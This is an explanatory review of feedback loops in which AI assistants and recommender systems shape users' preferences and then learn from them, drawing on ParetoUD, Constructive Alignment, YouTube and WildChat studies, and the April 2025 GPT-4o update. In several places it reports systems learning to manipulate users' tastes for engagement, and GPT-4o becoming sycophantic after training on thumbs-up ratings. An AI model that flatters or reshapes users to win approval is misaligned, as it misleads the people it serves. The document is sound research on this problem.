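| Those she has at each moment | Recommender systems that maximise engagement over time | Praise |
| Those she has at the end | RLHF, in which people judge finished responses | Praise |
| Those she has at the start | Long training against a fixed reward model | Criticism |
| Those she would have had without the assistant | Some research on recommender systems | Criticism |
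| Those she has at each moment, if the assistant leaves them unchanged | None | Criticism |
| Those she has now, ignoring the future | RLHF that looks only at the next response | Criticism |
| Those that someone else considers correct | Proposals to correct for human biases | Depends who decides |
| All those she could come to have | None | No feedback |

RLHF appears twice because people judge a response after reading it, when it may already have influenced them, and because training ignores everything that happens after they judge it.

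Relying on people's final preferences gives an assistant the most freedom to manipulate them, though it seems reasonable because they know more by then. Praising the novelist scores 10 by her final preferences, while criticising her scores 2. Praise still outscores criticism by 5 to 1 over a single week, so shortening the horizon doesn't help in this case.

Relying on her original preferences avoids this problem but can prevent changes for the better. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained to satisfy Charlie, a man who currently approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage these patterns, which he might otherwise have come to question. Periodically retraining the reward model might not help, because a user whose preferences the assistant has kept in place will express them again.

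Serving a user's original preferences can also change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that takes this ambition seriously encourages him until he becomes a poet, but he then hates being one. The assistant should still keep him writing poetry if it goes by his original preferences.

Judging the assistant by the preferences she would have had without it avoids freezing her in place, but gives it no credit for helping her develop beyond them. Requiring the assistant to leave her preferences alone is safer still, but in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples it permits only inaction. Ignoring the future leads to clickbait. Privileging one set of preferences requires someone to decide which set is correct, which was the original question.

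Some recent work assumes that users' current preferences are the right ones. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether a model can keep up with changes in a user's preferences, and counts a response as wrong if it suits an earlier preference. This is sensible for its simulated users, whose preferences change because of events in their lives. But the same rule would also count it as a success if an assistant taught users to prefer flattery and then flattered them.

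### Asking every possible self

The last answer in the table, ParetoUD, is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy passes if it is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person could come to have. The developer then picks a passing policy that no other passing policy can beat under some of those preferences without doing worse under others.

Criticism fails because it scores −6 by the novelist's changed preferences, and praise fails because it scores −4 by her original ones. One chapter of criticism and one of praise also fails, since together they score −1 by her original preferences. On these figures, any random mixture of criticism, praise and silence fails unless it is all silence.

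ParetoUD compares each option with inaction, so inaction itself always passes. Kanwal and Tran argue that ParetoUD would therefore often recommend inaction in practice, but the developer has to settle for it only when nothing better passes. Fixing a bug in someone's program, for example, would probably suit every version of them and so pass. The problem arises when a person's possible preferences conflict, which is also when guidance is most needed.

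ParetoUD also rules out behaviour that conflicts with preferences the user may never have. The novelist comes to dislike criticism only if the assistant praises her first, so a dislike she would never develop is enough to rule out an assistant that always criticises her. Counting only the preferences that actually arise would allow the criticism. But if Bob already believed in conspiracy theories, it would also allow the assistant to keep showing them to him indefinitely, because he would never develop preferences against it.

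Carroll and colleagues accept that their criterion is very cautious. They suggest that if no action meets it, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. They also accept that some products, such as educational assistants and therapy chatbots, exist to influence people.

### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran start from the view that an assistant's influence on its users is unavoidable and often good. In their proposal, Constructive Alignment, the assistant maximises an estimate of the user's well-being over time, subject to five constraints on how it may affect them.

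1. **Inner coherence** limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, commitments and values.
2. **Reflective endorsement** limits how much the person would regret the whole course of events, looking back at the end.
3. **Bounded influence** limits how far the assistant moves preferences from where they would have been under some baseline.
4. **Epistemic integrity** forbids the assistant from making the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences less accurate.
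5. **Empowerment under uncertainty** tells the assistant to keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want.

Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as any appeal to final preferences, since the flattered novelist would have no regrets. Epistemic integrity might protect her if praise led her to believe that a poor chapter was good. But it applies only to facts, so it doesn't help when an assistant changes someone's taste for warmth or bullet points. In such cases, most of the protection has to come from bounded influence.

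That constraint compares the person's expected preferences under the assistant with those under the baseline. The distance between them must stay below a maximum at every step, and the sum of the distances must stay within a budget B. In the warmth example, with a baseline of 1, the distances after each generation are 0.2, 0.28, 0.31 and 0.32, which add up to about 1.12. A budget of 1 would therefore run out in the fourth generation, although taste has almost stopped changing by then. Even a small permanent shift will exhaust any budget if the period is long enough.

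Kanwal and Tran intend the cap at each step to limit the speed of change, but their formula measures the total distance from the baseline, so a sudden shift and a gradual one of the same size face the same cap. The formula also compares averages, so if an assistant were equally likely to push someone in either of two opposite directions, the expected shift would be zero and the constraint would allow it.

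These problems may be fixable, and Kanwal and Tran present their mathematics as a sketch. They leave open how to measure preferences, where to set the limits and which baseline to use, but they suggest stricter rules for systems with more influence and a baseline that depends on the setting. For education, the baseline might be a human tutor, and elsewhere it might be no intervention.

The choice of baseline can reverse which assistant uses up its budget for influence. Suppose a good human editor would have taught the novelist to value criticism more. An assistant that taught her the same thing would use up its budget if the baseline were no help, but not if it were the editor. With the editor as the baseline, an assistant that left her preferences exactly as they were would use up its budget instead.

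## What recommender systems show about the same loop

Recommender systems choose which videos, songs or products a website shows each user, and they have run a version of this loop for much longer than AI assistants have. A model predicts what someone will like, its predictions determine what they see, and their clicks train the next version. Recommenders clearly affect what people watch and listen to, but researchers have found it much harder to show that these systems change what people like.

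### Mistaking exposure for taste

Suppose a website offers two songs, A and B, and one in five visitors clicks on whichever song the site shows them. By chance, the site first shows A to 600 visitors and B to 400. The recommender uses clicks as a measure of taste and exaggerates the differences, showing each song in proportion to the square of its clicks in the previous round. An assistant trained with β at 0.5 exaggerates people's preferences by the same amount.

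| Round | Visitors shown A | Visitors shown B | Clicks on A | Clicks on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 120 | 80 |
| 2 | 692 | 308 | 138 | 62 |
| 3 | 835 | 165 | 167 | 33 |
| 4 | 962 | 38 | 192 | 8 |

By the fourth round A gets more than 20 times as many clicks as B, although visitors like the songs equally and nobody's taste has changed. Without the exaggeration, A would still keep the 60% share of clicks it got by accident in the first round in every later round.

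Either taste or exposure could therefore have produced the same click totals. Dividing each song's clicks by the number of visitors who saw it would solve the problem here, since the click rate is 20% for both. This correction is harder on a real website, where people click more on whatever is at the top of a list and different people see different items. A song the site never shows gets no clicks, however much people would have liked it.

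*When Predictions Shape Reality* uses separate terms for the two kinds of loop. In a model feedback loop, earlier predictions determine which data exist, as when a bank learns about repayment only from the loans it approved. In an individual feedback loop, decisions change the people themselves. The two songs are an example of a model feedback loop, while a reward model that shapes human preferences would create an individual feedback loop.

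Confounding can also make a recommender seem more influential than it is. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) cites estimates that recommendations generate 10 to 30% of websites' activity and revenue. These estimates are based on counting clicks, but someone who buys winter gloves and then clicks on a recommended hat might have searched for a hat anyway.

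### False predictions

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, tested whether a false prediction changes how people rate something they have just watched. They showed 206 people the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Most participants saw a rating that a recommender had supposedly predicted they would give. The rating was actually assigned at random, either 1.5 or 4.5 out of 5. Those who saw the high rating before the episode gave it 3.48 on average, compared with 2.78 for those who saw the low rating and 3.22 for those who saw no prediction. When the researchers described the recommender as an early test version, the gap between the high and low groups shrank from 0.70 to 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant.

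The predictions had about the same effect when people saw them after the episode, too late to change how much they had enjoyed it. The predictions probably influenced the ratings people gave. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a recommender can distort preference data than that it can change taste.

In another of their experiments, 61 people rated jokes alongside predictions from a real recommendation algorithm. The researchers had raised or lowered some of these predictions by up to 1.5 points. Ratings moved by an average of 0.35 points for each point of distortion. In a similar experiment with television programmes, ratings moved about half as much.

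This influence makes a recommender look more accurate than it is. Someone who would have rated a joke 3 but sees a prediction of 4 will rate it about 3.35, so the prediction appears to be off by 0.65 instead of 1. If the system learned each new rating and displayed it as the next prediction, the next two ratings would be about 3.12 and 3.04. The loop gain is 0.35, so the effect of a single false prediction soon fades. A system whose predictions were always too high would keep ratings too high. Adomavicius and colleagues leave open how much repeated bias could influence people.

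### False hits

Popularity charts can create a similar loop without machine learning. For *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website where 14,341 people could download songs they had never heard. Some participants could see how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. This information made the songs' success more unequal and harder to predict, although the best songs rarely did badly.

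Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, then misled visitors to such a market by inverting the songs' apparent popularity, so that the least popular songs looked like the biggest hits. The experiment let 12,207 people listen to and download songs. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the inversion did not last across the market as a whole.

Popularity may have changed which songs visitors to the original market tried without changing their taste. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) presents a model in which download counts and a song's position on the screen affect which songs people try, but the chance that someone downloads a song after hearing it stays fixed. The model closely reproduced the market's main results. When the website ranked songs by popularity, inequality in downloads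 was 0.51 in the market and 0.52 in the model, on a scale where 0 means that every song gets the same number of downloads.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The close fit shows that the totals can be explained without a change in taste, but it doesn't rule one out. Krumme and colleagues also found that songs with attractive titles were no more likely than others to be downloaded once people had heard them. But those people couldn't see the download counts, so the finding doesn't show whether the counts affected the judgement of visitors who could.

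If people do judge songs independently after hearing them, false popularity should partly correct itself, because a larger share of listeners download the good songs. In the model, downloads per 100 listens rise from about 39 in a market of normal length to 51 in a much longer one. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes another way this can happen. If enough people ignore popularity and pick the better option, it becomes more popular, which leads later people to pick it too.

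People may correct undeserved criticism more readily than undeserved praise. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment on more than 100,000 comments on a website similar to Reddit, in which researchers gave some comments a false first vote. A false upvote attracted more upvotes, while a false downvote attracted both more downvotes and more upvotes, which roughly cancelled out. A similar asymmetry in preference data would let undeserved praise persist while undeserved criticism disappeared.

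### Simulated users

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated groups of 100 users whose tastes never changed. In each round, every user picked one item based on how much they expected to like it and how high the recommender had ranked it. Users would pick the tenth-ranked item over the first only if they expected to like it more than six times as much.

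When the researchers trained the recommenders once, similar users chose more of the same items than they would have with ideal recommendations, but this effect soon faded. When they retrained the recommenders after every round, the overlap kept growing, and users didn't like what they chose any better. The users who benefited least from the recommendations tended to be those whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbour's. Anyone who saw only the choices might conclude that these users had come to share tastes, but the simulation made that impossible.

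In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes could change. They compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximises immediate engagement, with a far-sighted one that uses reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time. They judged each recommender's results by the users' preferences at the time, by their original preferences, and by the preferences the users would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

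| Recommender | Value by preferences at the time | Value by original preferences | Value by preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, trained on all three measures | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender achieved 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its results had slightly negative value when judged by the users' original preferences. Training it on all three measures largely solved this problem and reduced engagement by 30%. The short-sighted recommender also shifted users' preferences, but less strongly.

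Carroll and colleagues designed their simulation so that the recommender could increase engagement by changing users' preferences. The simulated users adopt preferences they expect the recommender to satisfy, and users with certain preferences are easier to engage because they choose more predictably. The results show what a recommender can learn to do to such users, but not whether real people behave like them.

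They also trained a model to estimate preference shifts using only the items users saw and chose, data a real company would have. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the far-sighted one's total value across the three measures, at 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33.

### Experiments with YouTube and Facebook

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) compared YouTube's recommendations with what real people chose to watch. They took the viewing histories of 125 Americans, including many heavy viewers of far-right videos, and had four automated accounts watch the same 60 videos from each history. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the person's history. The other three followed recommendations instead. One always chose the top video in the sidebar, one chose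 randomly from the sidebar and one chose randomly from the homepage.

On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the person had watched. The difference was small for people with centrist histories and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. In a second experiment, accounts with far-right histories switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though they stayed longer on the homepage, especially for accounts with long histories.

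This is good evidence that YouTube's recommender was not pushing people towards more partisan videos than they would otherwise have watched, at least after the company changed its algorithm in 2019. But the automated accounts had no tastes that could change. The people whose histories they replayed had already used YouTube, so the preferences that Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat as people's own may reflect years of recommendations.

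In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested 8,883 people in four experiments on an imitation of YouTube. In three of the experiments, people answered questions about their political views and returned a week later to watch up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, they chose the next from four recommendations. For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, and for others two did.

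The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they spent on the site, but had no detectable polarising effect on their opinions. The researchers didn't find a substantial effect in the fourth experiment either, where some people saw increasingly extreme videos. The surveys could detect some changes in opinion, because the first video, which was also assigned at random, did affect the views of political moderates. Each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, so Liu and colleagues can't rule out effects from years of use, or on a small group of susceptible people.

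Their review of earlier research includes two experiments with similar results. A large experiment involving content from like-minded sources on Facebook found no polarising effect. In the other, with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, researchers nudged people towards more balanced news. Those who were nudged watched more of it, but their attitudes didn't detectably change.

### Why the findings conflict

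Qiu and colleagues note that systematic reviews have not reached a definite conclusion on whether recommenders create echo chambers. They list one paper, by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, both among the studies that found such effects and among those that didn't.

Much of the disagreement arises because studies measure different things. Recommendations had clear effects on what people watched, but experiments that measured political attitudes found little effect. Neither outcome is quite the same as taste. A person could develop a taste for angry political videos without changing their mind about the minimum wage.

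The studies also compare recommenders with different alternatives. Chaney and colleagues used ideal recommendations as their baseline, Carroll and colleagues used random ones, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues used people's own choices. Someone who seeks out far-right videos may get recommendations that are more moderate than their own choices but much more partisan than a random selection. This helps explain why another study, which used 100,000 automated accounts, reported that YouTube's algorithm directed right-wing users to ideologically extreme content.

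Simulations can cover hundreds of rounds of retraining, but their results depend on the researchers' assumptions about how people respond. Chaney and colleagues assumed that tastes never change, while Carroll and colleagues built in a strong tendency for tastes to adapt. Experiments with real people avoid such assumptions but are usually too short to show whether small changes add up. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite studies that followed YouTube users for many months and found that the users did not, on average, watch more radical content over time. That makes a large cumulative effect less likely, but these studies had no comparison group without recommendations.

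### What carries over to assistants

The simplest form of confounding is less of a problem for reward models. An annotator comparing two responses sees both, so neither can win just because the developer showed it to more people. Exposure still determines which responses people compare. Reactions such as the hearts Meta used are more like clicks, because a user reacts to a single response without seeing the alternatives.

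The experiments with false ratings carry over least directly to assistants, because users don't see the reward model's scores. They are more relevant to annotators who see another model's verdict before giving their own. These annotators' verdicts might move towards the model's even if their taste stayed the same.

A recommender can choose only from what people have already made. This limits how far it can exaggerate a taste, although Chaney and colleagues note that companies such as Netflix and Amazon now produce programmes based on viewing data. An assistant writes new text for every request, so training can make it warmer or wordier than anything people wrote for it to learn from. People also reach many YouTube videos through links on other websites, whereas every chatbot response comes from the policy.

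The other major difference is that recommenders learn about each user separately, while developers train most assistants on preferences pooled from many people. YouTube's sidebar adjusted within about 30 videos when an account's viewing habits changed. A single user who grows tired of flattery has almost no effect on a pooled reward model, so for these assistants the loop requires many people's preferences to shift in the same direction. Even then, the assistant may not change until its next round of training.

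Qiu and colleagues argue that training on users' pooled preferences could create one echo chamber for all users, and that personalising assistants would only replace it with a separate one for each person. Among the recommenders that Chaney and colleagues simulated, the one that showed everyone the most popular items made choices across the whole population the most alike. It is also the closest of them to an assistant trained on pooled preferences. An assistant is more flexible, because users can ask for a shorter or blunter answer, but those who don't ask will get the style that pooled preferences favour.

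## Studies and cases that follow the loop all the way round

Nobody has yet followed the same people from one assistant to a successor trained on their later judgements. The closest attempt is *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, the paper with the trust threshold, which also analyses a year of real chatbot conversations. The other relevant case is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became more flattering after the company trained it on users' ratings, and that some users later fought to keep. Both cover more than one link in the loop, so the four tests from the options market (exposure, timing, rival explanations and substitution) apply to each.

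### A year of conversations on WildChat

WildChat is a public collection of conversations between people and OpenAI's models. Its creators gave free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to have their conversations recorded anonymously (*WildChat*, 2024). Qiu and colleagues used a version with 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over about a year. During that time, the service moved to newer versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Three of these switches had usable data from before and after: two for GPT-3.5-turbo (to the June 2023 and January 2024 versions) and one for GPT-4 (to the January 2024 version).

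If assistants learn people's ideas and repeat them back, people's messages should become more alike. Qiu and colleagues therefore predicted that the diversity of ideas in users' messages would fall over time, and that it would fall faster after each switch to a new version, because that version would have trained on more recent human data.

To measure diversity, they had a language model list the concepts in each conversation, such as "climate change". An algorithm arranged the resulting concepts, about 5.4 million in all, in a tree with specific concepts at the tips and broader clusters above them. Another model picked out the 2.5% most closely connected with morality, politics or religion, and most of the analysis concerns these "value-laden" concepts.

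For any two concepts, the tree has a smallest cluster that contains both. Two vaccines might share a small cluster, while a vaccine and a football team might share only the whole tree. Lineage diversity, the main measure, takes random pairs of concepts from people's messages and calculates

D = 1 − log(average of T/c) / log(T)

where T is the number of concepts in the whole tree and c is the number in the smallest cluster that contains the pair. Suppose the tree has a million concepts. If every pair shares only the whole tree, D is 1. If every pair shares a cluster of 1,000 concepts, D is 0.5, and if all the concepts are identical, D is 0.

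The formula makes D very sensitive to repetition. If 999 pairs in 1,000 share only the whole tree and the remaining pair is the same concept twice, D is again 0.5. A fall in diversity could therefore mean that people's ideas became narrower in general, or just that a few subjects became very popular. Qiu and colleagues removed one source of repetition, 97,809 conversations that opened with the same 75 characters as more than 75 others. Most of these came from people using the site to run their own software.

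Diversity could fall over a year for many reasons, so Qiu and colleagues looked for a change of slope at each switch. This method, called a regression kink design, fits one curve to the data before a date and another to the data after it, then tests whether the slopes differ where the curves meet. If diversity had been falling by 0.01 a month and then began to fall by 0.02, the kink would be −0.01 a month. Most other influences, such as growth in the site's audience, change smoothly, so they shouldn't alter the slope on the day of a switch.

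### Mixed results

The diversity of value-laden concepts fell over time in conversations with GPT-4, as predicted, but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo. Both trends were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have used the two models for different tasks, but they doubt that this explains such a large difference for moral and political subjects.

The prediction about version switches had better support. On the main measure, the slope turned downwards at all three switches. This is hard to reconcile with the overall rise in diversity for GPT-3.5-turbo, which had two of the switches. Both findings can be true only if something else pushed diversity up more strongly than the new versions pushed it down.

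Qiu and colleagues repeated the analysis with other measures. Depth diversity uses the height in the tree at which two concepts meet. Topic entropy reflects how evenly messages are spread across topics, and Jaccard distance measures how little two conversations overlap in topic. The results for the June 2023 switch and the GPT-4 switch held up well across these measures, but those for the January 2024 switch for GPT-3.5-turbo did not.

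They also estimated whether individual users' messages became less varied with each switch, using the most active 1% of users and adjusting for the date, their language and other differences. Each estimate covered between 181 and 272 people.

| Measure | GPT-3.5-turbo, January 2024 switch | Individual users, per switch |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage diversity, value-laden concepts | down (p < 0.05) | down (p = 0.07) |
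| Lineage diversity, all conversations | down (p < 0.05) | down (p = 0.50) |
| Lineage diversity, repeated openings removed | down (p = 0.15) | down (p = 0.35) |
| Depth diversity, value-laden concepts | down (p = 0.41) | down (p = 0.98) |
| Topic entropy, value-laden concepts | up (p = 0.06) | down (p = 0.035) |
| Jaccard distance, value-laden concepts | down (p = 0.63) | down (p = 0.030) |

All six estimates for individuals are negative, but only two are statistically significant, and no measure is significant in both columns. The two significant estimates come from measures that Qiu and colleagues treat as secondary because those measures ignore how closely topics are related. A strict correction for six tests would require a p-value below about 0.008, which is too harsh for measures that overlap this much, but the finding is still fragile. Qiu and colleagues describe the support as moderate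 and the evidence as early-stage.

### What the kinks could mean

A kink is evidence of the loop only if the new version learned from people who had used earlier ones. OpenAI's announcements don't establish this. *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) describes the June version of GPT-3.5-turbo as better at following developers' instructions and newly able to call outside software. In *New embedding models and API updates* (2024), OpenAI says the January version will follow requested formats more accurately and the new GPT-4 will leave fewer tasks unfinished. Neither announcement mentions new preference data, though OpenAI may have used some.

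Both announcements also state that OpenAI doesn't by default train on data sent through its API, the service that lets other software use its models. WildChat used the API, so its users' conversations probably didn't train the next version. Qiu and colleagues reply that this doesn't matter if WildChat users resemble GPT users in general. They describe the data as free of self-selection, but Ai2, the research institute behind WildChat, says the site mostly attracted developers and other people connected with IT. Its anonymity may also have encouraged conversations that people would avoid on a site that required registration.

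A new version could cause the same kink even if OpenAI had trained every version on data from people who had never used a chatbot. For example, if GPT-4 stopped leaving code unfinished, programmers might use it more, and the mix of subjects would shift. The kinks are therefore evidence, at most, that a model affects what people write.

The method also assumes that nothing else changed abruptly around the time of a switch. OpenAI scheduled the automatic move to the June version for 27 June 2023, around the start of the summer holidays in many countries. A sudden drop in homework questions could also change the slope of the trend. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that events close in time to a switch can make the results of a regression kink design misleading.

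Finally, the subjects people write about are a poor guide to their preferences. In an example from the instructions for extracting concepts, someone asks whether any government has studied "reality shifting", the supposed ability to move one's mind into another reality. The extracted concepts include "reality shifting", "government" and "conspiracy theory". A believer and a sceptic could ask the same question and get the same list, which also doesn't show whether either of them likes long or warm answers. In the worked example, people's taste for warmth could rise from 1 to 1.33 without any change in lineage diversity.

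WildChat therefore provides reasonably good evidence of exposure, since its users certainly encountered the models, although nobody knows how much of what they saw came from a reward model. The kinks provide some evidence on timing. WildChat provides only weak evidence against rival explanations, and it has no comparison group whose model stayed the same or learned from different people.

### Other records of how people use chatbots

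Nobody seems to have published a direct replication or rebuttal of the WildChat analysis, but three studies from 2026 are relevant. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) casts the most doubt on the overall trends. It examines Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024, using daily samples of conversations and the full histories of 11,905 users. Across the daily samples, users' sentences became about one and a half times as long, requests to look up simple facts fell from 62% to 49% of the total, and requests to write text nearly doubled.

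Individual users hardly changed (their sentences grew by about 6 to 10%). Most of the overall change came from new users who behaved differently from the start. This is composition change on a large scale, and anyone with only the daily samples could easily have concluded that Copilot was changing its users.

WildChat is especially vulnerable to this problem. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly 95% of the users in a later, larger version of the collection had only one conversation, so trends in the whole collection depend heavily on who happened to visit. The estimates for individual users avoid most of this difficulty, but they are the weakest part of Qiu and colleagues' evidence.

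Karnam and colleagues used donated ChatGPT histories rather than WildChat. The histories came from 300 people and contained 138,000 conversations. The diversity of topics per person rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025. If they used natural logarithms, as is usual for this measure, this is equivalent to going from about three equally common topics to between five and six. Part of the increase may be due to heavier use, since someone who has three conversations in a month can't cover five topics.

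This finding doesn't directly contradict Qiu and colleagues, because each person's interests can broaden while people as a group become more alike. If one person used to ask only about cooking and another only about tax, and both now ask about the same five subjects, each has broader interests but they are more like each other. But the finding makes it unlikely that using a chatbot narrows people's topics in every sense.

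In the donated histories, ChatGPT's manner also changed without users copying it. The share of its messages that presented it as something like a person, for example by claiming to be glad, rose from about 30% to 60% after mid-2024. The share of participants' messages that treated it like a person stayed between 20 and 30%. Even so, the proportion of participants who used it as a companion at least once a month rose from around 40% to nearly 70%. GPT-4o arrived during this period with new voice features, and people were more likely to treat ChatGPT as a companion when they spoke to it aloud, so the increase could have happened without a change in users' tastes.

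In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) used WildChat to study how 7,955 users phrased their requests, regardless of topic. People typically settled on two to four ways of asking within about five conversations, but their phrasing did not converge with other people's. On a scale where identical phrasing scores 0, different people's requests stayed about 0.156 apart, while successive requests from the same person differed by only 0.08 to 0.11. If the models had been pulling everyone towards the same phrasing, the distance between people should have shrunk.

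Zhu and colleagues also found 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 and then tried GPT-4. The phrasing of their GPT-4 prompts differed from that of their recent prompts about as much as a beginner's early prompts differ from one another. A change of model can evidently unsettle people's habits, and here it led people to experiment rather than become more uniform. But these people chose when to switch, perhaps because they had a new kind of task, whereas users in Qiu and colleagues' study did not choose the version changes.

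### One hundred simulated users

Qiu and colleagues also simulated a loop with 100 artificial users, all generated by GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. Each user started with a written opinion on a topic from a Reddit debating forum. One topic was whether population decline would benefit future generations. Another was whether people would remember Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the late US Supreme Court justice, as having failed her own ideals by not stepping down when she was ill.

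In every round, the agents consulted an authority, also played by GPT-4.1 Nano. They took it for an expert, but it had formed its opinion by reading theirs. The agents then revised their opinions according to how much the researchers had told them to trust the authority. A larger model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

On all four topics, the agents converged near one end of the scale, at around 0.1 or 0.9, and this held across eight runs. On Ginsburg, they began in two opposing camps, with an overall average near 0.5. After 200 rounds, they had gathered around 0.9.

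The agents' convergence isn't surprising, since they were told to trust the authority and had no other source of information. They would have converged even if the authority had learned nothing from them. But a feedback loop alone can't explain why they moved to an extreme. An authority that only averaged opinions centred on 0.5 would send back 0.5. In the trust-threshold theorem, too, the final belief is a weighted average of what people have measured. Something else must have pushed opinions to an extreme, perhaps a bias in GPT-4.1 Nano for or against Ginsburg, or a tendency to restate opinions more strongly. Qiu and colleagues report that some agents became more moderate instead, and that how often this happened varied with the language model.

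The simulation is weak evidence about people for the same reason. A hundred copies of one model share its quirks, so any quirk will look like a social trend. Real users disagree about how far to trust a chatbot, talk to each other and sometimes lose interest. The simulated authority also read everyone's opinions directly instead of training on their choices between responses, which is the step that matters most for reward models.

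### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is a real case in which users' feedback changed a model. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the responses. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside other changes including better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI later judged that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

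It isn't clear how new OpenAI's use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was. In its first statement about the episode, the company described them as a normal part of how it shapes its models' behaviour. The new part may have been a separate reward based on them.

Users preferred the update in the live test that Hill and Valentino-DeVries described. But OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, to assess models in its live tests, so the same kind of feedback helped train the model and then helped decide whether the training had worked. A model trained to earn thumbs up should do well on such a test even if it got worse in other ways. OpenAI's other evaluations generally looked good too, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

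OpenAI first tried to fix the problem two days after the release, by changing the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The episode is fairly good evidence for the later steps of the loop, since users' judgements went into training and the resulting model was more agreeable. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had compared the update with an otherwise identical one trained without the thumbs signal. OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment of several changes made together.

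The loop is complete only if earlier use of ChatGPT also changed which answers people gave a thumbs up. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, and OpenAI had updated its personality and helpfulness several times, so regular users might have learned to expect agreement and reward it. But people may have rewarded agreeable answers just as readily the first time they used a chatbot. To tell the difference, OpenAI would have needed to compare regular users' ratings with their ratings from before they used GPT-4o, or with those of similar people who had used something else. It has published no such comparison.

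The quick reversal also casts doubt on the idea that a year of GPT-4o had taught people to want flattery. If it had, more of them should have welcomed the update. But the people who complained may not have been the ones who gave the thumbs up, and OpenAI's account doesn't separate the two groups.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o, and many users objected to the new model's colder manner. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied the reaction on Reddit. They also studied an earlier protest by users of Replika, a companionship app that abruptly removed erotic roleplay in February 2023. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes their analysis of 54,861 posts from the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT and from 13% to 38% for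 Replika. Some people wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". About 15% of the ChatGPT posts that expressed this kind of loss also mentioned mental health.

OpenAI restored access to GPT-4o, but on 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). Users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI said that business customers could keep GPT-4o in their customised chatbots until 3 April, and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure probably understates how many people liked the model, since most people use a product's default model.

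The protests are good evidence that some people had become attached to GPT-4o, but they don't establish that it changed anyone's taste in responses. People who already liked warmth may have stayed with it while others moved on. Some users also had practical reasons to object. OpenAI says that paying users wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model. People who post on Reddit are unlikely to be typical users, as De Freitas acknowledges.

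The month-long trial of warm chatbots suggested that people can become attached to a model without acquiring a general taste for its style. Someone who mourns GPT-4o might find the same warmth irritating in an unfamiliar model, and their ratings would then not train the next reward model to favour it.

In its retirement notice, OpenAI said that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o "directly shaped GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2", including their personality. This is the closest any developer has come to describing the whole loop in a publication. People used a model, became fond of it and asked for more like it, and the company changed its next models to suit them.

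But OpenAI doesn't say that it trained a reward model on these people's judgements. Managers can read complaints and order a friendlier product without any new preference data. OpenAI's response included controls for tone and warmth, which let people who like warmth have it without training the model to be warm to everyone. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to make ChatGPT warmer, and might have made the same changes even if nobody had grown attached to GPT-4o. According to The Decoder's summary of reporting by the *New York Times*, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition in October 2025. GPT-5 wasn't connecting with users emotionally, and the company wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

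The case's evidence is weakest on substitution, meaning whether a different assistant would have led people to prefer something different. Nobody has checked what people want in a successor after a year with a blunt assistant. They should ask for bluntness if use creates the preference, but for warmth if people simply like warmth.

### The evidence by link and by test

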